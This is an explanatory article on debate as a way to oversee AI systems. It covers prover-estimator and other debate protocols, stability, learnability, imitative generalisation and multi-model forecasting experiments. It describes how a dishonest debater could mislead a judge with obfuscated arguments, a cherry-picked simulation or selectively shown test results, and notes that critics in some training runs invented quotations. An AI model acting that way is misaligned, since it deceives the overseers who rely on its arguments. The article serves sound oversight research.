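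The number of ratings depends on how much the conclusion could shift if opinions about single steps shifted slightly. If $K$ measures this sensitivity, the number grows with $K^2$. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as $K$ stays fixed, but it can still be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings when $K = 1$. (A version that the researchers verified with Lean, a program for checking proofs, uses different constants.)

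Doubly-efficient debate leaves out every problem that a model can solve but whose solution it can't justify in a text of feasible length that people could check. The original debate game was meant for these problems.

### Giving probabilities instead of naming the false step

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes back to short debates that follow one path through a large argument. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

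1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob says how likely he thinks it is that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A computer uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each subclaim, and works out what the draw implies for the question. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
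5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the question.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Under the new rules, Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, whereas Bob had to find a mistake in Alice's argument under the older ones.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He then says that one of the ten subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because every random draw from Bob's distribution contains one false subclaim, which makes the conclusion false.

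Alice now picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a person judges it true, she gains 0.1 points, and if not, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice does no better by saying that 90% is too high. The protocol also gives her a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate, but she earns nothing for a false conclusion that Bob rates at 0. Bob has therefore defeated the argument without knowing which subclaim is false.

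In a sense, all ten of Bob's estimates are wrong, since nine subclaims are certainly true and one is certainly false. Alice can't exploit this because the subclaims look alike to her. Two things are computationally indistinguishable to someone if no test they have the computing power to run would tell them apart. Bob is safe if, on average over many questions, Alice can't distinguish the real answers from answers drawn at random from his probabilities.

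To prove that Bob can do this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start him with uniform guesses. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to remove her advantage, and they show that a limited number of adjustments is enough. If Alice could spot the false subclaim, a Bob with somewhat more computing power could spot it the same way and lower his estimate for it.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of subclaims, $q$, because it includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten. Nobody can carry out the adjustments in practice, since each one uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

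### When the conclusion depends on every subclaim

Now suppose that the conclusion and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates as before. His estimate for the conclusion is off by 100 percentage points, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only 10. Alice is right about everything, yet she gains only 0.1 points by challenging any one of his subclaim estimates.

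The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in each round. Increasing them tenfold would turn Alice's 0.1 into a full point. How much they have to rise depends on the stability of the argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every such $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion comes out wrong}] \leq \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

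A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has $\rho = 10$, because a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can be enough to make the conclusion wrong every time. A conclusion with more support is more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If errors are spread evenly, each favourable study must have a 25% chance of being wrong to make the conclusion wrong every time, so $\rho = 4$.

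An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can find a stable way to split the question and can answer every subclaim herself. An honest Bob can defeat false arguments whether or not they are stable. True arguments that are unstable also lose, because the protocol can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrected the definition.

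### Picking subclaims at random

Four researchers, three of whom had found and fixed that error, have since published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues from there until a person judges the last claim directly.

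Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and that this majority justifies it. If there is no majority, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the assumption. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false subclaim, even if he has no idea which ones are false. If Alice had claimed only 50 of the 99 papers, one false subclaim would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it could be as low as one in 50.

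In general, Bob's chance at each split is at least $1/\rho$, so his chance of following a false claim all the way down through $d$ splits is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three splits, this lower bound is 1/64, and about 190 repeated debates would catch a false conclusion 95% of the time. If every split had 99 parts, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom.

The new guarantee holds for each question, not just on average as in prover-estimator debate. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy no matter what the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may need a strategy tailored to a particular Alice, so a developer would have to retrain him several times whenever Alice changes.

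The restriction to stable arguments remains. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgements if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it has access to people's answers to questions but not to how they reach them. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but leave open whether a milder change to the black-box assumption would help.

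A stable argument may not need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes methods for a single model to prove its answer to a much weaker checker, provided the answer would survive a small share of wrong human judgements. If it would survive 5% of them being wrong, the checker needs a fixed multiple of 20 judgements, however many the full computation used. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. These methods require the whole computation to be specified in advance, while debaters can build their argument as they go. The paper also cites other researchers' proof that no such method works for every computation.

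### How little the judge has to read

Human time need not be the bottleneck. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge must read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the disputed result and the two inputs to it. For a computation with $s$ operations, the judge reads at most

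$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. This is 23 for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

The judge reads little more than the location of the error Bob points out. Like the PSPACE theorem, this one assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Learning to win

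Training has to produce debaters who can use these rules well. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy can exist even if no one can find it. In their model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides. After each debate they learn the verdict, but never the right answer.

One example repeats a single yes-or-no question. Alice can use a strong argument, which always leads the judge to the right answer, or a weak one, which lets Bob's reply decide the verdict. She doesn't know which is which. She has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob's reply then happens to get her answer approved, she has no reason to change anything and will repeat the mistake forever.

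Bob may have no reason to reply differently either. When Alice gives the right answer and the strong argument, he loses whatever he does, so if he cares only about his worst-case losses, all his strategies look equally good. Lechner and colleagues propose penalising him only for losses he could have avoided. With that change, Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average in this example.

Better scoring doesn't always solve the problem. In another example, competing debaters can be wrong in half the rounds even with the improved scoring, while debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. Both examples are artificial, but they count against the assumption that competition is always the best way to make debaters find the truth.

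Mistakes by the judge can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. If cooperating debaters would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge, $k$ wrong verdicts can in some cases make the number of mistakes grow in proportion to $k \times d$. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers, a similar number of wrong labels adds only about $k$ mistakes over a long run.

### What the overseer learns when Bob wins

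If Bob defeats a safety argument in prover-estimator debate, the overseer learns that the argument doesn't justify its conclusion, but not whether the bridge will ice over. In the example with ten subclaims, Bob ended up giving each a 10% chance of being false.

Bob's estimates would be more useful if they varied from claim to claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a code reviewer who often can't identify a bug but can tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely, and asks for tests there. If Bob rated the claims about the cooling towers at 70% and the claims about noise at 99%, engineers would know to check the cooling towers first and might discover the ice themselves.

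Bob can also doubt a plan without having noticed anything wrong with it. Suppose 20% of plans have a hidden harm and neither debater can tell which ones. Bob can rate every plan 80% likely to be safe, and Alice can't improve her score by challenging him. Her score would improve if she learned to recognise the harmful plans, so the rules do reward discovery.

The reward is small, though. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels of splitting, an Alice who is always right can secure an average of 1/256 of a point, or about 0.0039. Bob can limit an Alice who is right 80% of the time to little more than 0.0031. A single final round can change her score by almost a whole point, so it would take very many training debates to detect the difference.

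When Bob's random picks lead to a false claim, the judge sees a specific error that neither debater had identified. But this guarantee is strongest when false claims are common, as with the 17 wrong papers among 66. One model with the same list of claims and the same number of human checks could also pick at random, so the discovery would come more from the checks than from the competition.

These protocols also treat human judgement as correct on the basic claims an argument rests on, so a judge who wrongly believes that the vapour will disperse would still side with Alice.

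### A plan with one overlooked harm

Stability excludes cases where one overlooked step can ruin a plan. Suppose the power plant is safe only if 1,024 separate claims about its effects are all true. If Alice presents them together, $\rho$ is 1,024, and Bob can have her argument rejected as too sensitive.

Alice could instead split the claims in half ten times. Each split has $\rho = 2$, which would pass a modest limit on sensitivity. But if one claim is false, Bob still reaches it in only one debate out of 1,024, and catching it 95% of the time would take more than 3,000 debates. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that, for an argument like this, any black-box checker needs at least 820 human judgements to be right at least 90% of the time, which is hardly better than checking every claim.

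A warning is much more stable. Alice needs only one real harm to show that the plant is dangerous, so errors in the rest of her list don't matter. Her case for the ice depends on only four facts, so $\rho = 4$. If the warning is false, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false fact, and 11 debates would expose it about 96% of the time.

Engineers can make some safety arguments more stable by adding backups. If the bridge had a heated surface and an ice sensor that closed it to traffic, one wrong claim about vapour would no longer hurt anyone. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest making human judgements more reliable by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote among several people. But engineers add backups only against dangers they have considered, and a vote doesn't help if most of the voters share the same mistaken belief.

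All of this assumes that one of the 1,024 claims concerns the vapour. Li and colleagues' theorem requires that, for every split accepted in the debate, correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. They expect this to be easy for people to verify. But if a split leaves out road conditions and nobody notices, this requirement is not met and the theorem does not apply.

### Tests with real models

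None of these theoretical papers tests its protocol on language models, and a literature search found no such test of prover-estimator debate. The Lean proof for doubly-efficient debate confirms the mathematics but not the assumptions about what models can do.

Some experiments share features with the theory. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic with different roles, as the paper on prover-estimator debate recommends, but their critic argued against whole solutions instead of giving probabilities for subclaims. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. A proof is a hard case for the new rules because it usually fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check mathematical subclaims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces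 of uncertain evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also recommend getting explicit probabilities from models, either by sampling several answers or by reading the probabilities a model assigns to its own words. In an equal-effort test of new foresight, experimenters would need to record separately how often the judge rejects a flawed plan and how often anyone names the flaw.

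## Can argument foresee events that depend on facts nobody has?

In Irving and colleagues' paper on debate, debaters show the judge small parts of something too large to read, which works only if they can't lie about what they reveal. The paper briefly mentions a coin that nobody ever uncovers, where debaters can't usefully argue about whether it landed heads or tails. Even if both had watched it land, one could say heads and the other tails, and the judge couldn't check either claim. The mine gallery under the power plant's pond is a harder case because the debaters haven't seen it either.

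An honest debater can still say that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance and can show that it is justified. Alice might say that the files can't settle whether there is a gallery, and Bob could win only by finding a survey that settles it. If judges accept such claims too easily, debaters will plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice constant pleas of ignorance, but they might not notice a single debate in which Alice should have admitted ignorance and didn't.

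A probability is more useful than a plea of ignorance, but the rules have to score it properly. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an honest debater who says 98% and a dishonest one who says 99.99%. If 98% is right and the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore score debaters by the logarithm of the probability each gave to what turned out to be true. The honest debater's average lead is then

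$$0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx 0.086.$$

The rare cases in which the overconfident debater is badly wrong now outweigh the many small wins.

### A winter with chance in it

Debaters can settle a dispute about a long simulation by repeatedly halving the disputed part until the judge has a single step to check. This works only if the simulation is deterministic, meaning that each state leads to exactly one next state.

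Suppose instead that the wind on each of 90 winter nights is equally likely to come from the north or the west, and that the bridge ices over when the wind is from the north on a frosty night. Thirty of the nights are frosty. Alice wants the plant approved, so she presents a simulated winter in which the wind was from the west on all 30 frosty nights. Whichever half Bob challenges, the debate ends at a single night with a west wind, which is plausible. But the chance of a west wind on all 30 is $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion.

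Irving and colleagues consider several replies Bob could make. He could look for a quantity that is implausible over the whole winter. If he counts 45 north winds and 45 west winds, he will see nothing odd, because the oddity is that Alice has put her north winds on the mild nights. To find it, he has to think of comparing the wind with the frost, and Irving and colleagues doubt that a revealing comparison exists in every case. Bob could also present an equally plausible winter with 15 nights of ice. This is good evidence that one simulated winter can't settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a typical winter.

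Fixing all the random draws before the debate makes the simulation deterministic again, so the PSPACE theorem applies. But Irving and colleagues think real debaters probably couldn't learn to play this version, especially if the system is chaotic, and they leave the problem open.

The debaters might do better to argue about how often ice forms. Alice could claim that it forms in 40% of a million simulated winters, and Bob could point to the half of the winters that she has miscounted. They would need about 20 such splits to reach a single winter, and would then have to debate it night by night. Irving and colleagues point out that even a simple average requires a debate this long, and that the judge has to understand how the debaters describe each subset.

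### Errors in the starting measurements

In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If an error in the wind speed doubles every two days, an error of 0.01 metres per second becomes about 10 metres per second after 20 days, and measuring twice as precisely extends the useful forecast by only two days. Alice and Bob could agree on a calculation with no false step for the judge to find, and both still be wrong about day 20.

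Missing facts can limit a forecast even when the system isn't chaotic. The physics of water seeping through rock may be simple, but if nobody has measured the rock under a pond, even a flawless calculation of the seepage will start from a guess. Debate can expose that guess if someone challenges it, but it can't supply the measurement.

Frequencies are often easier to predict than single events. Nobody can say in May whether a bridge will ice over on 14 January, but 30 years of weather records may give a good estimate of how many icy nights to expect each winter. This kind of forecast depends on patterns in data, which debate has trouble with.

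### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from many examples. Debate checks the first kind. A model that has read the maintenance records of 500 power plants might correctly expect trouble on a new bridge without having any chain of steps to show the judge. The judge could check any one record, but would still have to decide how much the 500 plants have in common with the bridge.

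As a complement, they suggest Christiano's idea of "learning the prior", also called imitative generalisation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains it with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some in the new photos are on grass. A network could fit the labelled photos perfectly by learning that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", but it would then fail on huskies on grass. People would find that rule silly and prefer one about large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves.

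The method searches for a set of written instructions, $z$, that people find plausible and that would have led them to the right labels:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big].$$

$P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions $z$ before seeing any data, and $P_H(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability they would give to label $y$ for photo $x$ if they followed those instructions. $D$ is the set of labelled photos. Models learn to imitate both judgements, because people could not judge every candidate. People then use the best instructions, $z^*$, to label some of the new photos, and a final model learns to imitate their labelling.

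The same could happen with power plants. Suppose every plant in the records with an icy road nearby is in one northern district. The rules "plants in that district ice roads" and "vapour ices roads on frosty nights" would fit the records equally well. People would find the second far more plausible, and it would correctly predict ice near a plant somewhere else. The search might even find a rule nobody had thought of, which people could use to make predictions they couldn't make before. For the gallery, though, the search could at best provide a frequency, perhaps that one pond in 40 in old mining districts has a tunnel beneath it, which would be a reason to drill.

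People make the new predictions using $z^*$ itself. If a model were instead asked for a prediction and an explanation, the explanation might have little to do with how it reached the prediction.

The write-up calls the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". Searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient to guide the search. Some knowledge, such as what a model knows about how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. One alternative is to make $z$ a neural network with notes on what its parts do, but then somebody has to check that a part labelled "husky detector" isn't detecting snow. The instructions may also be far too long for a person to read, though debate and amplification could help by finding the relevant passages.

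### Dissent among people

Much of the long line of research on whether disagreement helps people think compares authentic dissenters, who believe what they are saying, with devil's advocates, who argue against the group because someone asked them to. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two others also favoured a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, participants heard either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had assigned it. The arguments were identical, and the experimenters had written all of them in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

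In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Authentic dissent did better than a devil's advocate, whether or not the group knew what the devil's advocate really believed. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

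The difference between assigned and sincere arguments may matter for how researchers set up AI debates. Most experiments assign each debater a side, which makes one of them something like a devil's advocate. It is unclear whether language models respond differently to the two kinds of argument.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro tested two forms of assigned dissent by giving 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticises the plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, which presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

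The researchers counted thoughts and solutions or rated their quality, but did not test whether anyone predicted events better. The same caution applies to the premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down why. In a premortem on the power plant, someone might well mention the ice on the bridge, because they could do so without accusing the designers of a mistake. But the team would also list dozens of failures that will never happen. Testing whether premortems improve forecasts would require collecting probabilities before and after the exercise and comparing both with the outcomes.

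In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that revealed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about risks to humanity. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the follow-up in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI over the next century. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptical group put it at about 0.1%. After working together to understand why they disagreed, neither group had moved much towards the other.

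The project may have helped both sides better understand their disagreement. We can't know from it whether anyone's forecast improved, because the outcome is decades away. Agreement wouldn't have been evidence of accuracy, since two groups can just as easily converge on a wrong number.

### Language models that forecast together

Researchers can test language models on hundreds of questions whose answers the researchers have but the models don't. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. Three models each gave a probability, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The researchers took the median of the three forecasts in each round. They measured log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

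| Group | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same background facts | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models, different facts | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model, same facts | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model, different facts | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Only the change in the first row was statistically significant, and it was about as large as raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Its $p$-value of 0.017 would not pass a standard correction for testing four groups, which requires a value below 0.0125. Some of the gain could also come from the extra forecasts, because the three models made six in all and Schneider and Schramm compared them with a median of three.

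The copies gained nothing, as the martingale theorem would predict. The study provides little evidence about pooling facts, because the background facts didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts even when each model worked alone.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested pooling more directly on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. Its system, InfoDelphi, shows three copies of a model the most relevant half of the documents and divides the rest among them. The copies exchange forecasts and reasons once, and the system gives more weight to the more extreme forecasts. The table shows Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

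| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.201 |
| Standard multi-agent debate | 0.202 |
| InfoDelphi without discussion | 0.206 |
| InfoDelphi with every document shared | 0.193 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.178 |

Standard debate did no better than one model by this measure. The advantage of dividing the documents is less certain, because three runs with what appears to be the same model averaged 0.189, very close to the 0.193 for sharing everything. The evidence for discussion is stronger, since it improved the average score of all three models tested when the documents were divided. Sharing reasons also seems to matter, because InfoDelphi's score worsened to 0.211 when the copies shared only their numbers.

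Discussion can also fail to combine facts. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites HiddenBench, a benchmark that scatters the facts needed for a decision among the members of a group. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. If one model can read all the facts, giving them to that model may be safer than relying on a group to share them.

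Simple averaging is hard to beat. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which the combined forecasts of twelve language models were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares several ways of combining ten forecasts on a set of 498 questions. A single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140, where lower is better. Two other methods gave a model a role somewhat like a debate judge's, and both did worse than the average. A model that read all ten forecasts and reasoned to a final number scored 0.1168, and a model that had to pick the best of the ten scored 0.1191.

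The same experiments also show why a better score needn't mean new foresight. Forecasts by language models tend to be too close to 50%. Pushing the average forecast towards 0 or 1 with a fixed formula, which added no facts or arguments, improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. That was a bigger improvement than any form of discussion or review produced in that system. A debate that only made the debaters more confident could improve their scores in the same way, without raising any consequence that nobody had considered.

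### Debaters who can look things up

Tools change what debaters can find out. A debater who can run code can simulate a thousand winters to work out consequences of facts already in the files, and one who can search the internet can find facts others have recorded. But finding the gallery requires a new measurement, such as a borehole.

On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the AIA system made its forecasts, search improved its score from 0.3609 to 0.1002 (lower is better). Without search, the system lacked recent news and did worse than always answering 50%, which would have scored 0.25. On the 498 older questions, search improved its score only from 0.1230 to 0.1140.

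In a further test, a supervising model read the ten forecasts, identified where they conflicted, and searched for evidence to settle the conflict. If it was highly confident in its revised forecast, the system used that instead of the average. This brought the score to 0.1125, and the final forecast beat all ten of the originals on 3.8% of questions, compared with 0.6% for the model that only reread them. The improvement over a plain average is tiny, and the comparison did not include a significance test. Still, it is plausible to use disagreements between forecasts to decide what to search for, and then settle them with the evidence found.

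To credit the disagreement for any improvement, researchers would have to test a single model that can spend the same number of extra searches on whatever it chooses. If all ten forecasters make the same mistake, the supervisor has no disagreement to investigate.

As with the coin, the judge also has to be able to trust the result. A debater's own report of an experiment isn't enough, especially since critics in some training runs have invented quotations. The output should go straight to the judge, along with a record of every test the debater ran. Without that record, Bob could run many tests and show the judge only a false alarm. If he runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, he has about a 40% chance of getting at least one.

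Whether competition leads to the right test depends on how the debaters score. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 5% chance of a gallery under the pond, and Bob agrees. Drilling would raise the judge's estimate to 100% if there is a gallery and lower it to 0 if there isn't. On average, it ends up at

$$0.05 \times 100\% + 0.95 \times 0\% = 5\%,$$

exactly where it began. If Bob's score rises and falls with the judge's estimate, he has no reason to pay for a borehole. He has one only if he thinks the judge is wrong. If he puts the chance at 20%, he expects drilling to raise the judge's estimate by 15 percentage points.

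The overseer's interests are different. If a collapse would cost 1,000 times as much as a borehole, a 5% chance easily justifies drilling, even though everyone agrees on the 5%. Awarding the whole debate to one side would help somewhat, because if Bob were losing, he would take a 5% chance of winning over no chance. But if he could afford only one test, and measuring the cooling fans had a 30% chance of revealing an illegal level of noise, he would measure the fans instead of drilling. The overseer would do better to pay for tests and choose them by how much harm they could prevent.

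*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree design decisive tests together. Debaters could do the same by saying what each expects a borehole to show before anyone drills. This would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, but neither debater will propose a borehole if neither has thought about mines. A person using amplification could ask what nobody has measured about each part of the design. The answers might include the rock under the pond before anyone suspected a tunnel.
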